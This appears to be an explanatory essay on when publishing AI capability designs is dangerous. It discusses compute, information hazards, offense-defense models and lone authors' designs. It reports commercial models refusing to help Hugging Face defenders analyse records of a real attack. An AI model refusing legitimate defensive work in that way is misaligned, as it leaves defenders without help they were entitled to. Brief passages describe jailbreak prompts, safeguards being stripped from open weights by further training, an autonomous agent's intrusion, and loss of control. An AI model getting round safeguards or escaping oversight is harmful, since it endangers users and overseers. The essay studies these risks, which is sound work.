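# Disclosure of dangerous AI designs, and the problem of publishers who belong to no institution

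## What is an AI capability design, and what makes publishing one dangerous?

An AI capability design is a description of how to build or train a more capable AI system. It may include an architecture (the plan of a model's internal connections), a training method, or working code. AI researchers routinely publish designs, and the field advances partly because they build on one another's work. Some researchers worry that a published design could give dangerous capabilities to people who would misuse them or lose control of what they built. Others answer that secrecy is also dangerous because it could leave a few rich companies and states in charge of the technology. Disclosure is harder to manage when the author belongs to no laboratory, university or company, because no employer, funder or journal is in a position to ask for a delay.

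### Training, weights and compute

The models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record these strengths are called weights, and they make up almost all of a trained model. Training a network means giving it an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong, so that later outputs are better.

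The first stage of training is the most expensive. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments initiated (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). But a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few, according to *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI (Barnett, 2026). The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and anyone who has them can skip the training.

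Compute is the amount of computation needed to train or run a model, and researchers count it in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a method yields for a given amount of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in algorithmic efficiency both as a reduction in the compute needed for the same capability and as an increase in capability for the same compute.

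The improvement from a single design can be measured as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and a new method needs only C/f(C), the new method's gain is f(C). A gain of 2 halves the compute needed. The gain is written as a function of C because some gains grow with the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the transformer, the architecture of most leading models, with the LSTM, an older kind of neural network. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Most of the smaller changes they tested gave a gain below 2.

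In the studies that Barnett cites, estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls overall range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

### Dual use and information hazards

Research is dual-use when its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Work on one virus has a fairly narrow range of such uses, while a better training method can improve models for almost any purpose their builders have in mind. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) gives this generality as the reason risk assessment is so difficult at the start of an AI project.

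The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for the wider problem. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the kinds he lists bear on AI designs:

- A data hazard lies in the specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a weapon.
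- An idea hazard needs no specifics. The thought of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer requires.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points at a potent item that is already public. An adversary has countless avenues to search, and the pointing shortens the search.
- A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field brings harmful capabilities into the world, with no particular enemy in view.

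Bostrom writes that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, and that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so his catalogue is not an argument for secrecy.

### What each form of publication saves the recipient

People can publish a design in more or less detail, and each step up the ladder spares the recipient a different kind of work.

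- A bare claim that something works saves the recipient the fear of a dead end. Bostrom notes that a mere demonstration of possibility can make it likelier that somebody replicates the feat. All the actual work remains.
- An idea narrows the search. "Train the model to write out its reasoning before it answers" is one sentence long, and a well-equipped laboratory could start experiments on it the same week.
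- A paper with a recipe (model size, data, settings, order of steps) saves much of the trial and error, which in AI means failed training runs. The recipient still has to write the software and find the chips.
- Working code saves the engineering. It matters most to less capable groups, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out.
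- Trained weights save the compute and the money. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how countries and organisations without specialised chips can download smaller models and adapt them on ordinary servers, and adds that the same openness lets users remove the safeguards.

Weights sit at the top of this ladder but are not a design. Meta released its Llama models with the code to run them but not the code to train them, so recipients can use and modify the models without learning how to train a successor. A company with a large data centre may well gain more from a good recipe than from the weights of a model weaker than its own. Shevlane and Dafoe write that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Different people fall in that zone for insights, code and weights. The lower steps also tend to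 lead to the higher ones, since a paper without code often prompts others to write the code.

A disclosure norm is a field's shared expectation about what to publish, when, and to whom. Shevlane and Dafoe rank fields from secretive to open, starting with the Manhattan Project, then locksmiths and influenza researchers, and finally the people who find flaws in software. AI has leaned towards openness. Crootof's *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019) says early leaders of machine learning created the prevailing norm on purpose, so that others could check advances and build on them. The norm has never required researchers to share everything. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine-learning researchers, respondents thought the field should encourage researchers to share the various parts of their research but not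 require it. Whittlestone and Ovadya observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish a fully runnable system.

### Four conditions for added danger

Publishing a design adds danger when the design works, when others would not soon have had it anyway, when the people who receive it have the compute and skill to use it, and when defenders cannot adapt in time. If any one of these conditions is far from met, publishing adds little danger.

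It can be hard to tell whether a design works. In 2020, Kaplan and co-workers published a rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later work found the rule inaccurate, in part because the experiments behind it were small. An author who has tested a design on a few chips can be sincerely wrong about what it would do on a hundred thousand.

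Shevlane and Dafoe separate two arguments for publishing that people often confuse. The first is that a would-be attacker could discover the design independently. If so, publication changes little, and they count that in its favour. The second is that some other group will publish the design soon anyway. They would exclude this argument from the decision, because every group can use it as an excuse. They would have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This seems right for a community that can coordinate, but it is less persuasive to a lone author who doubts that anyone else will hold back.

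Whether a recipient can use a design depends on what work it leaves to them. For most training methods, that includes a training run that costs far more than a private person can afford. Inventing a training method can cost much less. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations in the first stage of training and estimated that half of them could still have been developed under a cap of eight high-end chips.

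The options for defence vary most from case to case. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, but no patch can stop people from using a cheaper way to train models. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

Shevlane and Dafoe note that a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worthwhile for its benefits to science, economic growth or public oversight. Bengio and colleagues stress the benefits of open models to communities and researchers who could never pay for a training run. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that defenders can run such models on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities.

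### Three cases

The first case is a training method 5 per cent faster than the current best. By the four conditions, publishing it is close to harmless. Even at the slowest of the estimates above, a threefold gain each year, the field gains 5 per cent in a little over two weeks. Only those already paying for large training runs would notice the saving, and defenders would face nothing new.

The obvious objection is that progress consists of such steps. Bengio and colleagues raise it against judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, because increments that each look acceptable can compound into a large total. For training methods, some evidence suggests that gains compound only partly. Fifteen gains of 5 per cent would double efficiency if they multiplied in full, but when Gundlach and colleagues combined a set of improvements, efficiency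 rose by a factor of 7.9, not the 21.7 that multiplying the separate gains predicted. They also attribute 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two large changes, the move to the transformer and a corrected rule for balancing model size against data. Their largest test models had under 30 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so their conclusions about larger models are extrapolated. If they are roughly right, withholding every small speed-up would greatly reduce openness while causing little delay.

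Suppose someone finds a way to train a frontier model with a hundredth of the compute. At the rates above, the field would take one to four years to get there by itself. A run that now occupies 10,000 to 100,000 chips would fit on 100 to 1,000, putting it within reach of universities, mid-sized companies and many governments. Defenders would also lose one of their main tools. To restrain AI, Barnett proposes prohibiting training above a set amount of compute and monitoring large clusters of chips. Each gain in efficiency forces that limit down, and if a single consumer chip could ever train a catastrophically dangerous model, the approach would probably become infeasible.

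Publishing may be less dangerous than this suggests, for two reasons. First, the author may not know that the method works at full scale, for the reasons given above. Second, efficiency gains may cut the cost of existing capabilities faster than they extend the frontier, a possibility that *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, lists among its caveats. Newcomers would then mostly gain abilities that the world has already had some time to get used to. This is less reassuring if the richest laboratories can use the same method to go further, and it is hard to see why they could not.

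A jailbreak prompt is a text that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, such as instructions for making a weapon. It is not a design, because it doesn't teach anyone how to build or train anything and at most unlocks what an existing model can already do. It takes almost no skill or compute to use, so in that respect it looks worse than the 5 per cent speed-up. Unlike the speed-up, though, a jailbreak can sometimes be countered after it is published. A company that hosts its own model can roll out a fix to all users at once, although Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate, so one fix is unlikely to be enough. Developers of open-weight models cannot make anyone install an update, but users of those models can already remove the safeguards by further training, so a posted prompt adds little to what they can do.

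### The harms people fear

Misuse is the most familiar worry. Bengio and colleagues discuss fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Someone who trains a model from a published design decides which safeguards it has, if any, and no hosting company sees how it is used.

A second fear concerns competition between the strongest developers. Bostrom gives a military example in which a country can keep only about one generation of weapons secret. Inventing faster then does not lengthen its lead. It gives both sides more advanced weapons, perhaps making wars more destructive. A published AI design would reach every competitor at once. These developers already have the compute and skill to use it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a developer can put a better training algorithm directly into its next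 run. So publishing a design might add danger even if no private person could ever use it.

Another fear is loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This can happen without anyone intending harm. Barnett extends the label "catastrophically dangerous" to models that can substantially help to develop a harmful successor, so a design for automating AI research could qualify even if the first model it produced were harmless. The four conditions fit these last two fears less well than they fit misuse. The conditions are drawn largely from Shevlane and Dafoe, who wrote about deliberate attackers, suggested that the framework might extend to careless users, and set aside military instability and similar effects.

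The evidence for all this is uneven. Bengio and colleagues document AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks, but they do not say whether a publicly posted design has ever caused a catastrophe. Even Barnett, who wants governments to prepare for a halt, would let people keep running existing AI systems because, in Barnett's view, they are not catastrophically dangerous.

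## Can a person without a laboratory produce or use such a design?

A person with a few good chips can sometimes invent a better training method. But training a leading model with it takes about a thousand times more compute than eight such chips deliver in a year, so companies and governments that already own large clusters are usually best placed to use a lone author's design.

### The compute behind past innovations

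Barnett's 2025 study of 36 innovations is the main evidence on how much compute it takes to invent new AI techniques. Barnett started from Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which were among the best open models when they came out and whose developers had described the training in detail. Barnett listed the techniques that went into these models and their predecessors, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute of all the training runs in that paper. A cap on total compute, set at what OpenAI used to train its 2019 model GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the techniques, and the eight-chip cap would have ruled out a similar share.

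The transformer was one of the innovations that needed little compute. The experiments in the original 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and ran on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so developers could check that the results matched without training a whole model. Several of the nine still needed a lot of hardware at once. The developers of one method for splitting training across chips used the equivalent of about 480 H100s, the Nvidia chip that Barnett uses as a unit.

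The totals leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests at larger scale, so the true totals were higher. On the other hand, researchers at leading laboratories had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. The trend is less encouraging for a lone inventor, because among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median one in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s.

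Of the innovations on Barnett's list, 29 came from companies, 7 from universities, and none from people without an institution. Lack of compute can't be the whole explanation, since so many of the innovations took little of it. Skill, time and colleagues presumably matter too. The method may also undercount people without an institution, because the list is drawn from citations in company papers, and an idea from a forum can enter the literature under somebody else's name.

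### Gains that appear only at scale

A design that costs little to invent may bring much smaller gains on a small machine than on a large one. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of less than 100 at small scale. With a training budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to ten years of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, they could account for a factor of 3,360. The switch from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the other improvements multiplied it.

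A lone researcher could therefore invent something important without knowing it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, which anyone testing only on small models would throw away. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends this to a world short of compute, where researchers would have no incentive to look for such algorithms and no way to validate them.

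It is unsettled how general this is. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and they cite an argument that the 22,000 figure is about ten times too high. The main estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assume that efficiency gains are equal at every compute budget, though its appendix considers the possibility that they are not. Some gains clearly reach people with little compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several such techniques and found gains of up to 3.5-fold when resources were limited. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the choice between two common optimizers (rules for adjusting the weights during training) mattered about equally at every size they tried.

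### Designs that began as posts

Rotary position embedding, or RoPE, one of the techniques in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, first appeared on a blog. A transformer compares the pieces of a text with one another and needs information about each piece's position. RoPE treats the numbers that represent a piece as a set of arrows and turns each arrow by an angle proportional to the piece's position. If an arrow at position m turns by mθ and its counterpart at position n turns by nθ, their positions affect the comparison only through (m − n)θ, which depends on how far apart the two pieces are.

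Su Jianlin, a mathematics graduate in Guangzhou, developed RoPE in a series of posts in early 2021. In *Transformer Upgrade Path* (2021), posted on 23 March, Su aimed to combine the simplicity of absolute position codes with the better results of relative ones. By mid-April members of EleutherAI, an open research group, were reading the posts. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* reports that, in tests on models of up to about 1.4 billion weights, training converged about 30 per cent faster with RoPE than with the position codes used in GPT-3. The group also added RoPE to its public code. Google's PaLM adopted it in 2022 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and Barnett found it in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The experiments in Su's formal paper took about 10²⁰ FLOP, which eight H100s can perform in less than a day.

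Su was not strictly an independent researcher. Modular's *Rotary Position Embedding (RoPE)* (2024) lists everyone who wrote the formal paper as affiliated with a company, Zhuiyi Technology, although Su jokes on a web page about neglecting pure mathematics for neural networks and having few papers at the main AI conferences. An employer could in principle have asked for a delay, but no journal or conference had to approve a blog post.

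Other people working in public then addressed RoPE's weakness with long text. A model's context window is the longest text it can take in. LLaMA's was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its predictions became very poor on anything longer. By June 2023 a blogger called kaiokendev had extended the window to about 8,000 tokens by scaling down the position numbers, so that the token at position 4,000 is treated as if it were at 1,000. This keeps every position within the range the model was trained on.

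Researchers at Meta had reached the same idea. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) report in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that they heard of the blog post right before releasing their paper. They used 32 to 128 high-end chips to extend LLaMA's context window to as many as 32,768 tokens, and 1,000 steps of further training were enough. Ordinary further training had taken more than 10,000 steps to extend the effective window from 2,048 tokens to 2,560. Users on Reddit and GitHub were already trying the blogger's version with a form of training that needs less computing power.

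The next step was a Reddit post. *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, posted just after Meta's paper, pointed out that squeezing every part of the position code equally makes nearby words hard to tell apart. It squeezed the slow-turning arrows more and the fast-turning ones less, which worked without further training. A second Reddit post adjusted the squeeze to the length of the text. EleutherAI later recounted that a correction for models that do get further training first appeared as a proposed code change on GitHub.

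Companies were using the methods from these posts within about three months. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) described the methods that September in *YaRN* and noted that Meta's Code Llama already used the first Reddit method and Alibaba's Qwen 7B the second. The people who wrote the posts co-wrote the paper, by then listing the company Nous Research as their affiliation. Another co-author listed no institution.

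This episode also shows how a forum post can be left out of the record. Code Llama applied the first Reddit method by raising a constant in RoPE called the base. Barnett's catalogue attributes the idea of raising the base to an industry paper of September 2023, whose experiments used about 10²² FLOP. A reader of the catalogue would conclude that the idea came from a company and required far more compute than a forum user could obtain.

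If kaiokendev had not published, the idea would have come out very soon anyway, since Meta's paper was nearly out. It is harder to say how long the Reddit refinements would otherwise have taken, because no rival paper was about to be published.

Muon is a more recent case and more central to training. It is an optimizer that evens out each adjustment to a layer's weights so that a few directions don't dominate. Keller Jordan worked on it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s, and described it in a blog post in December 2024. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used a modified version to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights released in July 2025.

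### The case for doubting the next post

These successes were picked out in hindsight, so they are weak evidence about the average post. EleutherAI observed in 2021 that researchers had published a great many supposed improvements to the transformer but that very few worked across different tasks and code, which was part of why RoPE impressed the group. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites an older argument by the AI pioneer Rich Sutton that breakthroughs have come more often from simple methods fed with growing amounts of compute than from knowledge that researchers built in by hand. The paper adds that validating an idea by experiment also requires compute. On this view, a person with eight chips lacks both the main source of progress and the means to check a claim.

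So I expect most posts announcing a large gain to fail. This makes the average post less dangerous but doesn't help much with the exceptions, since the author and the first readers may have no quick way to recognize them.

AI assistance has made it easier to produce candidate designs. Schlak (2026) reports in the *Der Spiegel* article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* that AI has already improved pieces of code that affect how fast a model trains. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, told Schlak that an individual developer can now write much more code in the same time. In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), an AI agent edits the training code of a small language model, runs it for a few minutes on a single chip, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries again.

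Checking results is still the difficult part. Yang said in June 2026 that people still choose which part of the code to improve and that AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. A loop like Karpathy's avoids the evaluation problem by using a score that a computer can measure, but the score comes from a small model. The loop can find many improvements overnight without showing which of them would still help in a run a million times larger. Even so, it may increase the number of people who could publish a design worth worrying about.

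### Eight chips for a year

Using a design is a separate problem. Suppose its author owns eight H100s. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the price of sixteen at about $500,000, so eight would cost about $250,000. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. Assume that training gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones out of it, and that the chips run without a break for a year of 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds:

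8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³ FLOP

The published experiments behind 29 of Barnett's 36 innovations would each fit within that budget, although eight of the 29 used more hardware at once than eight H100s provide.

The eight chips supply about 10²³ FLOP a year, far too little to train a frontier model. Barnett's figures imply that frontier runs in 2025 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. At the upper end, the eight chips would need a thousand years, so the design would have to cut the compute a thousandfold for the run to finish in one. In the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues, even the move from LSTMs to transformers saved less than that. Some capable models took much less compute to train. Scher and colleagues give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the design would have to cut the compute 40-fold or 50-fold to train one of these in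 a year.

Ordinary progress may close the gap without a breakthrough. A thousandfold reduction takes a little over six years at the slowest rate Barnett cites in *The Closing Window*, and less than two at the fastest. But if gains shrink with the size of the run, someone who stays at eight chips will wait longer than either estimate. A person could also get the same 10²³ FLOP sooner by renting 96 chips for a month, unless controls on access to compute prevented it.

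### Who else could use the design

The same calculation gives very different results for larger clusters. The table optimistically assumes that each chip is as productive in a large cluster as in a small one.

| H100-class chips | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | Efficiency gain needed to finish within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 1,000 years | 1,000-fold |
| 100 | about 80 years | 80-fold |
| 1,000 | about 8 years | 8-fold |
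| 10,000 | about 9 months | none |
| 100,000 | about 1 month | none |

Suppose the author posts a design with a real tenfold gain. The author would still need a century to train the model. A university consortium or mid-sized company with 1,000 chips could train it in under ten months. A company with 100,000 chips could already train it without the design, and would now finish in about three days or use the saved compute to train a stronger model. It could also match a year of computing on the author's eight chips in about 40 minutes, so it could find out whether the method works at scale long before the author could.

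Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with larger budgets have gained more from new algorithms than smaller developers. If so, a posted design could widen the lead of the strongest developers even though everyone can read it. States that cannot buy enough of the best chips would have a different reason to use it, because greater efficiency partly makes up for missing hardware. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* therefore concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but cannot fully prevent it.

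Methods that make the first stage of training cheaper seem unlikely, for now, to let a hobbyist build a frontier model at home. Competition between the strongest developers is the more realistic worry.

### Cheaper ways to use a design

However, some designs do not require training a model from scratch. They may instead concern post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a finished base model to follow instructions or reason step by step, or agent software, the program around a model that lets it plan, use tools and work through long tasks. Barnett's 2025 catalogue covers neither, and Barnett notes that post-training generally took much less compute than training the base model.

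The gains can still be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in first-stage compute, although such models cost more to run. The context-window methods also took little compute to apply. Peng and colleagues needed further training on less than 0.1 per cent of the original data. If compute falls in the same proportion, adapting a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would need about 10²³ FLOP, or one year on the eight chips. Adapting a model of DeepSeek-R1's size would take about two weeks.

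Agent software may need no training. Its author can test it, and a reader can use it, with only access to a good model and enough money to run it. The difference between inventing a design and using it is therefore very small for agent software, though it is large for first-stage training.

The user still depends on a model that somebody else paid to train, and a company that hosts its model can cut off access, though not once people have downloaded the weights. Post-training may also become expensive, because developers are putting more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that gains from agent software could also depend on scale, in which case the best-funded users would benefit most. Even so, I think a post-training recipe that works on a strong open model deserves more caution than an equally large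 saving in first-stage training, because far more people could use it on the day it appears.

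## When does publishing a design help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a design makes it available to attackers and defenders at the same time, so the effect on security depends on which side gains more. In 2020 Shevlane and Dafoe set out a framework for comparing how much harm a publication would enable with how much it would help people prevent. They left aside the wider benefits of open science.

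### The framework

Shevlane and Dafoe first consider what attackers would have known without the publication. Publishing helps attackers less if they could have made the discovery themselves, especially if they share what they know.

Another factor is whether attackers can understand and apply the research. Some attackers don't read research papers or can't follow them. Others understand a paper but lack the money, equipment or further knowledge to act on it. Defensive research can help attackers too, since the design of a detection system may show them how to evade it.

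The same questions apply to defenders. A warning helps them a lot if it identifies one of many hidden dangers, but very little if the problem was already obvious. Defenders also have to be able to act on the warning. A solution has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for all its users at once, but flawed locks have to be replaced one by one.

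Almost all these factors favor disclosing software flaws. A quick patch can remove the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding one is usually easier than making a scientific discovery. Telling the public is therefore reasonable once the software's maker has had time to prepare a patch.

Disclosure seems to help attackers more in fields outside computer security. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. Owners had no cheap remedy, because they would have had to replace their locks by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where such disclosure was normal, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe also note that the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

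### Why the lesson of software may not carry over

AI researchers had borrowed the software argument. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students replicated it to show that holding it back was futile. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, published a similar model and argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against misuse.

Shevlane and Dafoe reply that misuse of AI often exploits ordinary social habits, which are much harder to change than code. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can remove that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it on telephone calls could require surveillance and would sometimes flag real people. Detectors can also make the remaining fakes harder to catch.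 In tests of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, the articles that got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

Defenders are sometimes the people most likely to discover a result independently. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, so they may learn little from a publication while weaker attackers learn a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They also advise judging a whole line of research rather than a single paper. Some critics, for example, called GPT-2 harmless because its text was hard to steer, but later work soon began to remove that limitation.

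Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis is harder to apply to capability designs. Most of their AI examples are systems with a recognisable misuse, such as faking a voice. A better training method has no particular victim, and defenders can also use it to build better models. So whether defenders use better models for protection as quickly as attackers use them for attacks matters more than whether anyone can patch against the design.

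However, much of the current worry about AI concerns attacks on software, which can be patched. This restores only part of the old case for disclosure, because a patch protects nobody until people have tested and installed it, and an attacker needs only one unpatched machine.

### A calculation with invented numbers

The comparison can be written as a simple formula:

added harm = (months gained by attackers × harm they do per month) − (months gained by defenders × harm they prevent per month)

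Suppose attackers would do 10 units of harm a month with a design. Publishing it gives them 12 extra months to use it, or no extra time if they discover it themselves. Suppose publishing also gives defenders 6 extra months, in which they would prevent 8 units of harm a month, or 48 units in all.

With a 20 per cent chance of independent discovery, attackers gain 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 months on average. The added harm is 96 − 48 = 48 units, so publishing makes things worse. With an 80 per cent chance, they gain only 2.4 months. The added harm is 24 − 48 = −24 units, so publishing makes things better. The added harm is zero at 60 per cent.

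The common defence that attackers would have found the design anyway can turn a harmful publication into a useful one only if attackers are likelier than defenders to have the design already. The sign changes here only because the defenders' position stays the same. If defenders can discover the design just as easily, their gain from publication shrinks in the same proportion as the attackers' gain, so publication becomes less harmful but never useful.

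The formula also assumes that harm accumulates month by month. It is a poor guide to a catastrophe that nobody could reverse.

### Who is held back by withholding?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the difference between attackers and defenders mathematically. In its scenario, a laboratory has already trained a dual-use model and must decide how to release it. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model or using a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers depend mostly on easy public access. The defenders are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money.

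Each of the first and last groups waits a random time for an adequate substitute. If a group finds one at a constant rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). If the model is worth q to the group, releasing it now raises the group's expected capability at time t by

q × e^(−λt)

A group gains more from publication the longer it would otherwise have waited. This leads to Commey's main result, that withholding gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access over defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster than the defenders do.

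In the baseline, adversaries would wait about 13 months on average for the model without release, and defenders about 17. The model is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. After one year, release has added about 0.43 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.47 to the defenders'. This result can easily reverse. For example, if the model is equally useful to both, but adversaries would otherwise wait five years on average and defenders eight months (rates of 0.2 and 1.5 per year), release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries.

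A release can help defenders more than adversaries and still be unjustified, because opportunistic attackers have few alternatives and so gain almost its full value. Commey therefore also counts misuse by these attackers, the general benefits of access, and a one-off penalty for releasing weights that nobody can take back. The table compares four policies at the baseline and across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

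| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Chosen defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Commey chose the values to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide. In the baseline, the best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but that is close to the two-year maximum Commey imposed, so the length means little.

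A head start for chosen defenders is useful only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, even an unlimited head start succeeds only one time in nine.

Restrictions on commercial AI models hindered a defender in July 2026, after an autonomous agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines. Commey notes that the case does not show how often such refusals happen, or that releasing weights would have prevented the attack.

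The model fits a lone author's decision only loosely, because it concerns the release of weights and holds the release of training code fixed. Controlled access works because a company can monitor how customers use a hosted AI model and cut them off. Nobody can monitor the use of a method that way once someone has learned it. An author can keep a design private, publish it, or tell a few people and trust them with it.

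### How long does a withheld result stay exclusive?

The waiting times in these calculations are guesses, but there is some evidence about how quickly rivals catch up. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that reinforcement learning had improved the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem, and that results kept improving with more training and more time spent reasoning. It did not explain how to reproduce the training. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and its reasons for hiding the rest included competitive advantage, user experience and the wish to monitor the model's reasoning.

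About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, along with its weights and a description of the training. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* notes that a smaller preview version had come out in November, only two months after o1.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a fairly simple method. For each question, the model produces 16 answers. A program gives each answer a reward r for being correct and for following the required format, then compares it with the others:

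advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. DeepSeek first applied this to an existing base model without showing it human examples of reasoning. That model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. OpenAI had reported 74 per cent for o1 with one attempt per problem. Each company ran its own tests, so the small difference means little.

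DeepSeek would probably have needed more than four months if OpenAI had not announced its result. OpenAI had said publicly that the method worked and roughly what it was, and the learning algorithm that DeepSeek used was already published. Catching up can also take much longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* uses WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and finds that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 did not fully catch up on the same test.

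The research organisation Epoch AI measured the delay more systematically in May 2026. For each day from January to late May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which no model of any kind was significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than every model available on the earlier date. Epoch had previously found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

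These figures are probably too low. Epoch points out that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although outside hosting companies may degrade the open models, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests.

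The lag also varies by subject. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for cyberattack skills, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But the institute warned that this estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps two closed models made in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months.

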